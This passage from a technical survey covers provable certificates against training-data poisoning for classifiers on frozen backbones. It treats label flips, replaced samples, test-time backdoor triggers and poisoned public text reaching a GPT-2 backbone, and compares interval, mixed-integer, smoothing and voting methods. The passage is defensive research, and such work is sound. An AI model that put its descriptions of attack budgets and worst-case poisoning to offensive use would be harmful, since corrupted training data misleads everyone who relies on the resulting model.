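Robust pretraining lowers ordinary accuracy. In Wicker and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the digits fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to ε_t. With ε_t at 0.01, it fell by 3% on chest X-rays and 5% on images of skin conditions. Robust pretraining therefore reduces the maximum possible certified accuracy, but brings the certified accuracy closer to that maximum. Sosnin and colleagues report no matching run with an ordinary backbone, so the net benefit on the retinal scans is unmeasured.

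The requirement also limits who can use this kind of certificate. People usually freeze a backbone because somebody else has trained it at great expense, and they can seldom retrain it robustly. For a typical downloaded backbone, a guarantee computed this way may be vacuous against pixel changes, but guarantees against label flips don't have this problem.

### Replaced scans and the clipping level

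The guarantees are weaker if the attacker can replace both a scan and its label. Sosnin and colleagues give no single crossing point for this case because the result depends on the clipping level κ.

If an attacker replaces 600 scans in a batch of 6,000, the new scans can change the average gradient for each weight by up to 0.1κ, and removing the 600 genuine scans can change it by up to another 0.1κ. A lower κ should therefore tighten the bounds but also slow learning from genuine scans.

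Sosnin and colleagues state the reverse, that raising the clipping level κ increases certified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. They probably meant stronger clipping, which is a lower κ, because the statement conflicts with their own formula and with the privacy experiment, where Wicker and colleagues used the same network. In that experiment, a lower clipping level reduced accuracy and increased the share of predictions certified as stable. Accuracy on Drusen scans ranged from about 60% to 86% depending on the clipping level. For small numbers of added or removed scans, well over 90% of test inputs had a certificate.

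These certificates only cover stability, though, and a model that has barely learned anything from the new scans will be very stable. As κ is lowered, certified accuracy must eventually fall because the model will not have learned to recognise Drusen. The best κ for certified accuracy is therefore likely to be an intermediate value.

The privacy experiment could use ordinary pretraining because, with clipping, the bounds don't depend on the backbone's sensitivity. Users of an ordinary backbone can therefore also cover pixel changes with a certificate against replacement, since slightly altering 500 scans is a special case of replacing them. If the backbone is very sensitive and the head was trained with clipping, this certificate may be tighter than one made specifically for pixel changes.

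### Triggers at test time

In the last set of results, on backdoors, Sosnin and colleagues allowed the same maximum pixel change ε in the training scans and in the trigger added at test time. Certified accuracy fell below 50% at ε = 0.009, or about two grey levels, even with no poisoned training data.

That is less than half the pixel change that the guarantee tolerated on 500 training scans. Averaging explains much of the difference. An altered training scan is one of 6,000 in its batch, so its effect on the weights is diluted. A trigger acts directly on the scan being classified, and the resulting uncertainty passes through the whole network without being averaged. Robust pretraining evidently did not prevent this, possibly because the dense part was retrained without the robustness penalty, which encourages insensitivity to small changes.

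Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to such changes at test time. The failed proof alone doesn't establish that, because the bound may be loose. They add that tighter verification of the finished model could give stronger guarantees. Better bounds on the training process would not help with the result at 0.009, because the trained weights there are known exactly and only the test scan is uncertain.

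Poisoned Drusen scans can't affect the pretrained model, but a trigger can still change its answers. A fair comparison would therefore use its certified accuracy under the same triggers instead of its accuracy on clean scans. The guarantee also covers only triggers within the ε limit, so it would not cover a backdoor already in the backbone that responds to a larger trigger, such as a bright patch in one corner.

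## Training several layers on fixed features for steering and film reviews

The retrained part of the retinal-scan classifier probably included a hidden layer. The heads in two other experiments certainly have hidden layers. One predicts steering angles from camera images, and the other classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

### Steering angles on a new video

PilotNet is a network that turns an image from a car's front camera into a steering angle. Sosnin and colleagues pretrained it on videos 2 to 6 of Udacity's public driving dataset. They then froze its four convolutional layers and fine-tuned the dense layers on video 1, which has difficult lighting. The dense layers have 100, 50 and 10 units. The first has 100 weights for every feature it receives, so even 1,000 features would mean training more than 100,000 weights.

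The attacker can change only the labels, which here are the recorded steering angles. In each batch, the attacker can shift up to n labels by up to ν in either direction. Since the images don't change, the backbone doesn't need robust pretraining.

Each batch has 10,000 images, 30% of them new. Sosnin and colleagues illustrate an attack with n = 300 and ν = 0.01, which shifts the labels of up to 300 images by up to 0.01 each, or about 0.6 degrees if the angles are in radians. Those 300 images are 3% of the batch, or 10% of the new images if the attacker can reach only those. The attack moves the batch's average label by at most 0.0003. It would do more harm if all 300 images showed the same kind of scene, such as a left-hand bend. A model that fitted the false labels perfectly would then steer wrong by about 0.01 on those images.

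For each image, the certificate gives a range that contains the steering angle predicted by every model the attacker could produce. Sosnin and colleagues draw the predicted angles as lines on the camera images. The certified range can be wider than 0.6 degrees, partly because the bounds are loose and partly because a shift in the training labels can cause a larger shift in a network's predictions.

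Fine-tuning reduced the error on video 1. The certified limit on the mean squared error rose with n, at a rate that depended strongly on ν. Sosnin and colleagues show this in a graph and give no numbers in the text, but the first training step explains the pattern. With squared error, the gradient for a weight is 2(ŷ − y)s, where ŷ is the predicted angle, y is the label and s is the sensitivity of the prediction to that weight. If s is about the same for every image, moving n labels by ν changes the average gradient by at most 2nνs/b, where b is the batch size. For the illustrated attack, that is 0.0006s. Moving 30 labels by 0.1 would have the same effect, because only the product of n and ν matters in this step.

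Squaring the error then magnifies the difference. Suppose the clean model is wrong by 0.02 on some image, and poisoning can move its answer by 0.05 either way. The certified squared error is (0.02 + 0.05)² = 0.0049. If ν doubles and the range doubles with it, the certified error becomes (0.02 + 0.10)² = 0.0144, almost three times as much.

As with the retinal scans, the guarantee is useful as long as the certified error is lower than the pretrained model's error on the same video. The published bounds cover only video 1. Old images make up 70% of each batch, which should help the model keep what it learned from the other videos, but no certificate covers its performance on them. The bounds also apply only to recorded images. In a moving car, a different steering angle changes the camera's next images, and small errors could add up in ways that a per-image limit does not capture.

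### Film reviews as GPT-2 vectors

Wicker and colleagues used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to turn IMDb film reviews into vectors of 768 numbers. They used these vectors to train a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and about 77,000 weights. They trained it on 40,000 reviews in batches of 20,000 for 50 epochs, or 100 steps.

Accuracy rose from chance to nearly 80%. Testing each attack size k takes 55 seconds, so testing ten takes about nine minutes. Wicker and colleagues generally needed fewer than ten.

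A prediction is certified at k if replacing any k reviews in each batch cannot change it. Predictions for some test reviews were still certified at k = 50. Wicker and colleagues plot the certified share for each k during training but give no percentages in the text. The share can only fall as k rises, and they report that the guarantees weaken as training continues.

Wicker and colleagues suggest stopping early to get stronger guarantees. How much accuracy that would cost depends on how soon the model approaches 80%.

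Fifty reviews are 0.25% of a batch, but in the worst case all the bad reviews fall in the same batch, so the guarantee covers only 50 in the whole dataset, or 0.125%. Assigning reviews to batches at random helps less here than it did with the retinal scans because there are only two batches. If 80 bad reviews fell at random into two fixed batches, one batch would get more than 50 of them about 2% of the time.

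### From privacy to poisoning

Wicker and colleagues developed these certificates for privacy. If a prediction would be the same with or without any given person's review, it reveals nothing about that review. They use the certificates to calculate how little random noise a system can add to its predictions while still protecting the people in the training data.

The same certificate works against poisoning because it guarantees stability under any changes to up to k training points, no matter who makes them or why.

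Wicker and colleagues define their property in terms of adding or removing up to k examples. Their formula for each batch allows k removals and k additions at once, which is equivalent to k replacements. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues make the connection explicit and use one replacement model for both general poisoning and differential privacy.

The certificate applies to the model's answer before a private system adds noise. That noise can change an answer that no poisoning could have changed. Someone concerned only with poisoning can leave the noise out.

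Some stable predictions may be wrong. With accuracy at 80%, at most a fifth of all predictions are stable but wrong. If 70% of predictions were stable (an invented figure), between 50% and 70% of all predictions would be stable and correct.

Wicker and colleagues also certified predictions against removal alone, which matters when someone has the right to have their data deleted. They certified a similar share of predictions against about twice as many removals as replacements. This fits the clipping formula, in which the removed and added examples can each contribute about half of the change.

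Removal certificates are also useful against poisoning. Suppose a company suspects that somebody added up to 100 fake reviews to its dataset without deleting any genuine ones. Removing the fakes would restore the clean dataset. If removing any 100 or fewer reviews would not change a prediction, then the clean data would have given the same prediction, provided that the genuine reviews keep their places in the batches.

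The change of purpose from privacy to poisoning matters more for the backbone. Wicker and colleagues assume that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on public data, separate from the film reviews. This is reasonable for privacy, since public text has no secrets to protect. It offers little reassurance about poisoning, because an attacker may find it easier to plant text on the public web than in a private dataset. Separation matters for both purposes. If GPT-2's training data had included the same reviews, an attacker who altered them could have changed the feature vectors as well as the head, and the certificate covers only the head.

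### What the hidden layers cost

With a hidden layer, even the genuine examples can add a lot of uncertainty. In the first step of the film-review experiment, the weights are exact and clipping keeps each gradient between −0.1 and 0.1. Replacing 50 of the 20,000 reviews can move a weight's average gradient by at most 2 × 50 × 0.1 / 20,000 = 0.0005 in either direction, so the gradient interval is at most 0.001 wide.

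After more steps, the weight intervals may be too wide for AGT to determine whether a hidden unit is on or off for some reviews. Suppose this happens for 1,000 genuine reviews, and that each contributes a gradient of 0.1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Those reviews add 0.005 to the width of the interval, five times as much as the replaced ones. The budget k doesn't limit this increase, because the attacker hasn't touched these reviews. A linear head has no units that switch on and off, so small changes in its weights cause only small changes in its gradients.

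Wicker and colleagues tested how a network's depth affects the batch size needed for certification. They trained networks of different depths on about 5.5 million records of American Express customers to predict who would default on their credit-card debt, and looked for the smallest batch that let them certify at least 95% of test predictions at k = 50. Networks with four layers needed batches of more than a million records.

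This is better evidence about trained layers than the household-electricity experiment, where the attack changed the inputs. Here, the genuine inputs stay exact, so the uncertainty comes from the trained weights and the replaced records. With batches of a million, one pass through the data has only five or six steps. Wicker and colleagues set aside the effect of such large batches on accuracy.

PilotNet's head also has four trained layers, counting the output, but its batches are a hundred times smaller. Its guarantees probably still hold because the attack is milder and the training is short. If each of the two epochs is a pass through all 31,573 images in the dataset, training takes six to eight steps. The learning rate also falls quickly from 0.25, following 0.25/(1 + 10t). If t counts steps, the first step accounts for about 80% of the sum of the learning rates. In that step, the head's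 weights and each hidden unit's on-or-off state are still known exactly, so most of the learning happens before either becomes a source of slack. On the same assumption, the first of the 100 steps in the film-review experiment accounts for only about 30% of the sum.

The two budgets are hard to compare by counting examples. In the first step, shifting 300 angles can change a weight's average gradient by 0.0006s, and replacing 50 reviews can change it by 0.0005. If s is close to 1, the two attacks can change the gradient by about the same amount, although one alters six times as many examples.

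In later steps, the loss function limits uncertainty more for the reviews than for steering. If the predicted angle is uncertain by some width u, the gradient of the squared error is uncertain by 2u, however large u becomes. The loss for the reviews first turns two scores into probabilities. If each score is uncertain by u, each probability is uncertain by at most u/2 and never by more than 1. However, a fairly wide range of angles can still be informative, whereas a yes-or-no prediction loses its certificate as soon as the interval allows the other answer.

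### A head with 18 weights

In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained a much smaller head on IMDb reviews. Their frozen backbone is all-mpnet-base-v2, a model that turns sentences into vectors of 768 numbers. They compressed each vector to eight numbers and trained a linear classifier with 18 weights on 20,000 reviews. Each training step used all the reviews, so the budget per batch is also the budget for the whole dataset.

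Ghitu and Wicker computed parameter intervals for up to 512 replaced reviews, or 2.6% of the data. They used these intervals to decide how much noise to add to the finished weights, so that the classifier could be published without compromising privacy. They therefore report accuracy at different privacy levels, not the share of predictions that are stable. Passing test reviews through the same intervals would give that share, but an interval for 512 replacements does not by itself show that any prediction is stable at that level.

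The results still give indirect evidence about stability. Under the looser of two privacy definitions, the noisy classifier was about as accurate as the version without noise, even at a fairly strict privacy level (ε = 1). Wider intervals require more noise, so the intervals must have been reasonably narrow, even after 1,000 training steps. The small number of weights partly explains this, but Ghitu and Wicker also used a "contractive" form of gradient descent, which presumably keeps the intervals from growing at every step as they do in ordinary training.

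They also tried heads with one hidden layer, and the linear head appears to have done best throughout. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looser bounds, because the noise also grows with the number of published weights. Ghitu and Wicker do say that the intervals loosen as they pass through non-linear layers, and they recommend their method for compact models or for a small trained part of a larger pretrained one.

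## Exact certificates when very few parameters are trained

A certificate can be weak because the attacker is powerful or because the bound is loose. For a very small head, we can find the worst attack exactly and see which is the case. If the attacker can flip one label out of 128, this takes 129 training runs, one for the clean data and one for each flip. With five flips there are about 265 million possible datasets, but mixed-integer programming can search them without training on each one.

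### A training run as one program

A mixed-integer program maximizes or minimizes a quantity subject to constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues write a whole training run in this form. Take a linear head with labels of 1 or −1 and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), which is zero once the score ŷ has the right sign and a size of at least 1. If the attacker flips labels, the constraints are:

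Attack: ỹ_i = (1 − 2s_i) y_i, where each s_i is 0 or 1 and Σ s_i ≤ n

Forward pass: ŷ_{t,i} = w_{t−1} · z_i

Gradient: −h_{t,i} ỹ_i z_i, where h_{t,i} is 1 if ỹ_i ŷ_{t,i} < 1 and 0 otherwise

Update: w_t = w_{t−1} + (α/b) Σ h_{t,i} ỹ_i z_i, summed over the batch

Here z_i is the feature vector of example i, t is the step number, and s_i = 1 means the attacker flips label i. Each s_i applies to the whole run, so a flipped label stays flipped on every pass and the budget n covers the whole dataset. AGT with plain intervals instead renews the budget for every batch.

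The solver first lets the yes/no variables take fractional values, such as half a flip. This allows attacks that aren't possible in practice, so the result is an upper limit on the real damage. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, setting one variable to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and repeats this within each branch. It drops any branch whose upper limit is below the damage of an attack it has already found. When the overall limit equals the damage of the best attack found, the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still a sound certificate.

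Hinge loss and squared error fit this form exactly, but cross-entropy does not. Shifted inputs make the program harder because the features become variables too, so the forward pass multiplies two unknowns. Substituted examples don't require gradient clipping here, but their values must be bounded. With a frozen backbone, one could allow any feature vector within a given range. The certificate would be sound, but it might count attacks that use feature vectors no real photograph could produce.

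### One flipped label among 128 points

Sosnin and colleagues tested this on half-moons, an artificial dataset of points in a plane whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They expanded each point's two coordinates into nine features, every power and product up to the third degree, and trained a linear classifier on them with 10 weights, including a constant term. The expansion never changes, so it serves as a frozen backbone. Training took 14 steps, with batches of 64 out of 128 points, and the attacker could flip one label. Under the constraints above, the program has 128 yes/no variables for the flips and 14 × 64 = 896 for the hinge loss.

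Two programs per weight, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, give an interval for each of the 10 weights. With plain interval arithmetic, the interval widths total 339.7 and the calculation takes 2.2 seconds. The exact program reduces the total to 15.3 but takes 3,240 seconds. Sosnin and colleagues also retrained the model with every possible flip and found that each exact limit was reachable.

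About 95% of the plain intervals' width is therefore slack. Part of this slack comes from renewing the budget at each of the 14 steps, which allows a different flip each time. The share of slack would probably be smaller on a larger dataset, since Sosnin and colleagues describe plain intervals as extremely loose with so little data.

The paper also tests versions of the program that need less computation. Some let the yes/no variables take fractional values, some replace products of variables with linear constraints, and some cover only a few steps at a time and pass the resulting intervals to the next program. The table gives the total width, followed by the time in seconds in brackets.

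| Steps per program | Fractions, linear limits | Fractions, exact products | Yes/no variables, linear limits | Fully exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
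| 14 (whole run) | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Keeping the yes/no variables reduces the width far more than keeping the products exact. Over the whole run, the width is 16.6 with yes/no variables and linear limits on the products, but more than 200 with exact products and variables that can take fractional values. Frozen features help explain this, because when only labels change, every product in the program has a yes/no variable as a factor, and linear constraints can express such a product exactly. The small difference between 16.6 and 15.3 may come from the limit of one hour per program.

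### What is lost between steps

Solving each step exactly but separately still gives a width of 198.5, because intervals do not record how the weights move together. Suppose a head has two weights, and flipping a certain label moves both from 0.5 to 0.6. An example with features 1 and −1 scores 0 in either case. But the intervals also allow one weight to be 0.5 while the other is 0.6, so the next program must allow scores from −0.1 to 0.1. This extra range carries into the next gradient and widens the intervals again. The next program can also flip a different label, since the intervals do not record which one the attacker has already flipped.

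Splitting the run can even make it slower to solve. Solving it as two seven-step halves took about 20 times as long as solving the whole run and gave an interval four times as wide. In the whole run, the starting weights are known, so the result depends only on which label the attacker flips, and there are only 129 cases. In the second half of a split run, the starting weights could be anywhere in a ten-dimensional box, so the solver has far more possibilities to rule out. The second half needs 20 programs, which would take 72,000 seconds if all of them hit the time limit. They took 67,847 seconds, so nearly all of them probably did.

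The same loss occurs again when the final intervals are used to classify new points, because each limit is exact but no single attack produces all the worst values together. Sosnin and colleagues compared the certified regions of the plane with the decision boundaries of the 128 poisoned models and found a small gap. Bounding combinations of weights, such as the difference between two of them, would narrow the gap.

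*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) solves an exact program for each training step and passes only intervals to the next. In the one-weight model described earlier, this would make the limits exact. With more weights, the method still loses the links between weights, but the intervals can shrink during training.

Lorenz and colleagues trained a network with about 100 weights on 100 half-moons points, and the attacker could shift every point by up to ε. At ε = 0.01, they certified 81.4% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for their earlier FullCert and 69.0% for AGT. At ε = 0.0001, all three methods certified about 84%, so the earlier methods left little room for improvement. The learning rate was 0.1, compared with 5 in the 14-step experiment, which probably helped the step-by-step method.

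The method solves two optimization programs per weight at every step. One pass through the data took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. Stronger attacks also make the search longer. With batches of 100, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of branches explored in the first two steps from 116 to 174,552.

In return, the programs can represent errors that a simple distance limit cannot. In a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues let each missing answer about mental health take any valid value and proved that 98.6% of test predictions would stay the same. For the ant-and-bee classifier, a similar constraint could allow for annotators labeling bees as ants but never the reverse.

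### Training and testing in the same program

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin and colleagues also include the test predictions in the program. The solver can then maximize the number of test errors without passing interval bounds from training to testing. This makes the certificate collective and removes the last source of slack, so the method is sound and complete if the solver finishes.

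Every model in the experiments was linear, with between 5 and 11 weights if each has a constant term. The training sets were 80 iris flowers, 100 half-moons points and 320 diabetes patients. Each program was limited to an hour on eight processor threads.

On half-moons, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. Part of the search retrains the model on many candidate datasets at once, which is enough to check every possible attack of up to about four flips. The rest of the method therefore extended the exact results by only about one flip.

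The solver could handle a much larger attack budget on the diabetes data, where the model predicts how far the disease will progress. It found the best way for an attacker to keep the loss high throughout training by shifting 50 of the 320 labels by up to 0.5 each. Under this attack, the loss swings up and down instead of settling. The larger budget was probably manageable because the model trains with squared error, which adds no yes/no variables to the problem.

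In all these experiments, AGT and the step-by-step method certified 0% accuracy. Wherever the exact method certified anything, the other two failed because their limits were too loose, not because the attacker was too strong. Plain intervals are still useful inside the exact program, which needs a starting range for each uncertain quantity. Sosnin and colleagues found that narrower ranges sped up the proof but did little to help the solver find strong attacks. Because the program starts from these ranges, its limit is at least as tight as AGT's even when the solver runs out of time.

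### Certificates with a fixed kernel

A support vector machine (SVM) classifies a test input t by the sign of Σ α_i y_i Q_{ti}. The kernel Q_{ti} measures how similar t is to training example i, and training sets each influence α_i between 0 and a limit C. A very wide network trained with hinge loss behaves like an SVM whose kernel stays fixed during training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this to express label flipping as a mixed-integer program. The program's constraints describe the SVM's optimum directly, so it need not follow each training step. The certificate is exact for an infinitely wide network and for any SVM with a fixed kernel. With finite width w, the network's output very probably differs from the SVM's by on the order of ln w / √w, and the certificate may miss some predictions that are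 robust. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies the same approach to altered inputs and backdoors, but Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that its certificates are not exact.

The exact certificate applies to a linear head on a frozen backbone, whatever the head's width. With the constant kernel Q_{ij} = z_i · z_j, computed from the backbone's fixed features, the SVM is a linear head trained to minimize its hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The certificate covers only the head that reaches this minimum, not one whose training stopped after a few passes. The program's size depends on the number of examples and not on the number of features, so 512 features are no harder to handle than 10. However, it can handle only a few hundred examples, according to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation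 Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026).

### Heads of realistic size

Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the search by choosing a very small C. If Σ_j |Q_{ij}| ≤ 1/C for every training example i, every influence α_i equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of Σ y_i Q_{ti}, a vote weighted by similarity. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the best attack flips the largest supporting contributions first. Suppose the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3, for a total of 12. Flipping the largest reduces the total to 2, and flipping the next reduces it to −6, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not two.

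This only requires sorting a list, and it also gives exact results for more than two classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Their frozen backbone was pretrained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, so flipped labels could not affect it. The classifier on top was effectively linear. Some test photographs had certificates against as many as 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set.

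Mohgaonkar and colleagues also ran AGT on a linear layer with the same features, trained for two passes, and it certified less at every clipping level they tried. The difference can't be attributed to slack alone, because the two heads were trained differently. The head trained with a small C is also harder to attack, since a small C limits the influence of every example. They describe that head's ordinary accuracy as competitive, though not necessarily the best available.

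Squared error makes exact certification easy even without a small C. In each training step, the new weights depend linearly on the old weights and on the labels:

w_t = w_{t−1} − (α/b) Σ (w_{t−1} · z_i − y_i) z_i

After any number of steps, the score for a test input is therefore c_0 + Σ c_i y_i, where the c_i depend on the features and the order of the data but not on the labels. With labels of 1 and −1, flipping label i changes the score by −2c_i y_i, so sorting these changes gives the worst attack, as before. Working backwards through the training steps gives every c_i and takes about as much compute as one training run per test input.

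Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the equivalent formula for kernel regression, which is squared-error training carried to its optimum with a penalty λ on large weights. It requires a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which they found too demanding for all of CIFAR-10 at once. A linear head can use a much smaller matrix:

c_i = z_i · (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ z_t

The rows of Z are the training feature vectors, z_t is the test input's feature vector, and I is the identity matrix. With 512 features, the matrix to invert is 512 × 512, however many training examples there are.

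Exact certificates against flipped labels are therefore feasible for a linear head with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, if the head is trained with squared error or a very small C. For ordinary hinge-loss training, the general program grows too quickly. Twenty-five passes over the 240 ant and bee images would need about 6,240 yes/no variables, and ten passes over 10,000 examples would need 110,000. On the half-moons data, the solver could not prove the worst case for six flips among 100 points.

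Sorting also fails when the attacker can alter or replace the inputs, because changing one feature vector changes the influence of every other example. It fails with hidden layers or cross-entropy loss too, because they break the linear relation between labels and scores. In these cases, only incomplete certificates are currently practical for heads of realistic size.

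## Random noise and voting against flipped labels on fixed features

An attacker who can only flip labels cannot change the training images, so anything computed from the images alone stays the same under every attack. A proof can therefore treat a backbone as fixed even if it was trained on the fine-tuning images, as long as that training didn't use the labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) were the first to build certificates this way, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They describe their work as the first to certify individual predictions against any type of poisoning.

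### Averaging over random label flips

Randomized smoothing averages predictions over random changes to the data. Earlier work added noise to test images to protect trained networks, and Rosenfeld and colleagues instead added noise to the training labels. In principle, one flips each label with a small probability q, trains a classifier on the resulting labels, records its prediction for a test input, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction.

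The noise blurs the difference between clean and poisoned labels. If an attacker flips r labels beforehand, the noisy label sets follow a slightly different distribution. A standard measure of that difference, the KL divergence, equals r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q), so each flip adds the same amount. If a share p of the noisy classifiers gives the majority answer, flipping r labels cannot change that answer as long as

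r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

More noise makes each flip count for less, but it usually also shrinks the majority.

A least-squares head removes the need to train thousands of classifiers, which would be slow. Its score for a test input is the weighted sum of labels from the previous section, Σ α_i y_i, with labels of 0 and 1. The influences α_i depend only on the features, so for each new set of noisy labels we only need to recompute the sum.

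Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random terms, to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the noisy score falls on the wrong side of one half. This calculation doesn't require sampling noisy labels, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than just with high probability.

Suppose the score for a photograph is the share of 100 training labels that say "bee", and 80 of them do. The plain head answers "bee" if the score is at least one half, so it withstands exactly 30 flips. With q = 0.1, the average noisy score is 0.74, and by the Chernoff bound, the chance that the noisy score is at most one half is less than one in ten billion. The formula then certifies 6 flips. With q = 0.01 it certifies 9, and with q = 0.0001 it certifies 12.

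The majority vote would also withstand 30 flips, but the formula certifies fewer because it uses only p and so must hold for every training procedure that could have produced the same p. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derive a tighter rule that takes longer to compute but certifies about twice as many flips. For a least-squares head, sorting the influences gives the exact answer of 30 with less computation. Noise is more useful for training procedures that are too complicated for the sorting method.

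### Where the features came from

| Data | Training examples | Source of the fixed features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | Network trained on the other eight digits | 94.5% ordinary accuracy |
| All ten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Statistical analysis of the images, without labels | Under 60% ordinary accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | SimCLR on the same photographs, without labels | 50% certified at 175 flips |
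| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without its dogs and fish | 81.3% certified at 23 flips |
| IMDb film reviews | 25,000 | Average of pretrained word vectors | About 79% ordinary accuracy |

Some of these backbones were trained with labels from other data. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that learning features from the poisoned labels could make the classifier worse. Doing so would also break the proof, because flipping a label would then change the influences α_i.

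The paper's formula for the head's penalty on large weights uses an estimate of the noise in the training labels, and an attacker can shift that estimate by flipping labels. This leaves a small gap in the certificate, which strictly holds only if the penalty is fixed in advance.

In the dog and fish experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended network with every layer frozen except the last. They could change the prediction for more than 99% of test photographs by flipping at most 23 training labels (1.3% of the training set), chosen separately for each photograph. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was certified correct on 81.3% of test photographs against up to 23 flips. Its certified accuracy falls below one half only if an attacker can flip more than 5% of the labels.

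The robustness comes mostly from the choice of head, and the noise mainly serves to prove it. With 1,800 labels and q = 0.0001, about 84% of the noisy label sets contain no flips, so the majority answer is always the same as the plain least-squares head's answer. The certificate therefore covers the plain head too.

Less noise also gave better certificates on the film reviews and CIFAR-10, but below q = 0.0001 the arithmetic needed so many digits of precision that it became too slow.

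### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the attacker's influence without adding noise. It splits the training set into k separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the most common answer. Each poisoned example can then affect only the model trained on its part.

The split must also be safe from manipulation. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by the sum of its pixel values, so adding one image cannot move any other image to a different part. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so the same part always produces the same model.

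Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c. The prediction cannot change if the attacker adds or removes at most

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

examples. The term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival class c′ comes earlier in the numbering, because the earlier class wins ties.

Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, with 60 for "bee" and 40 for "ant", and "ant" wins ties. The rule gives (60 − 41)/2 = 9.5, rounded down to 9. If nine votes switch from "bee" to "ant", "bee" still wins 51 to 49, but a tenth switch would produce a tie that "ant" wins. Replacing an image counts as one removal and one addition, since the old and new images may belong to different parts. A guarantee against nine additions or removals therefore covers four replacements.

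The certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, which leaves each model little data. With a hundred models, each would have two or three of the ants and bees images. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 models on about 20 images each. A single model was right 49.5% of the time, but the vote was right 93.4% of the time. Half of the test images were certified correct against 509 additions or removals.

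CIFAR-10 photographs are much harder to learn to classify from so few examples. For attacks that only flip labels, Levine and Feizi therefore learn one set of features from all the images, without using the labels, and share it among the models. Each model is a linear head trained on the labels in its part. They sort the images and assign them to the parts in turn, so a flipped label affects exactly one part.

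| Training on CIFAR-10 | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Budget at which half the test images are certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, from scratch | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 additions or removals |
| All layers, from scratch | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 additions or removals |
| All layers, from scratch | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Linear head on shared features | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 flips |
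| Linear head on shared features | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 flips |
| Linear head on shared features | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 flips |

The budgets in the two halves of the table can't be compared directly, because flipping labels is a weaker attack than adding images. The accuracy figures don't depend on the attack, though. With 50 photographs per model, fixed features raised a single model's accuracy from 23% to 76%. Voting needs models that can learn from very little data, which a good frozen backbone makes possible.

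The shared features worked so well that half of the test photographs were certified against 25 flips, the most that 50 parts allow. With 1,000 parts, the median certificate was 392 flips, more than double the 175 that Rosenfeld and colleagues achieved, also with SimCLR features.

Levine and Feizi took this to its extreme on the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. They grouped the images into two clusters without using the labels, then gave each "model" a single labelled image. Each model's predictions rely on the assumption that images in the same cluster share a label. The resulting classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. This was possible because the labels were needed only to determine which cluster was the 1s and which was the 7s.

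*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. If the conjecture is right, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided the voting models need as little training data as possible. *Run-Off Election* (2023) reports better certificates than plain partition voting, also with a deterministic ensemble.

A backbone pretrained on outside data could also help against added or replaced images. Each model would still depend only on its own part of the fine-tuning data, so the vote-gap rule would still hold. Levine and Feizi did not test this combination. In their experiments on such attacks, they trained all their networks from scratch.

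### The comparison on handwritten digits

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with smoothing and partition voting on MNIST, with flipped labels as the only attack. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each image to 32 numbers. Training took three steps, each using all 60,000 images, so the limit on flipped labels per batch was also the limit for the whole dataset.

AGT certified more images than smoothing when the attacker could flip only a few labels, but fewer when the attacker could flip more. It never did better than partition voting.

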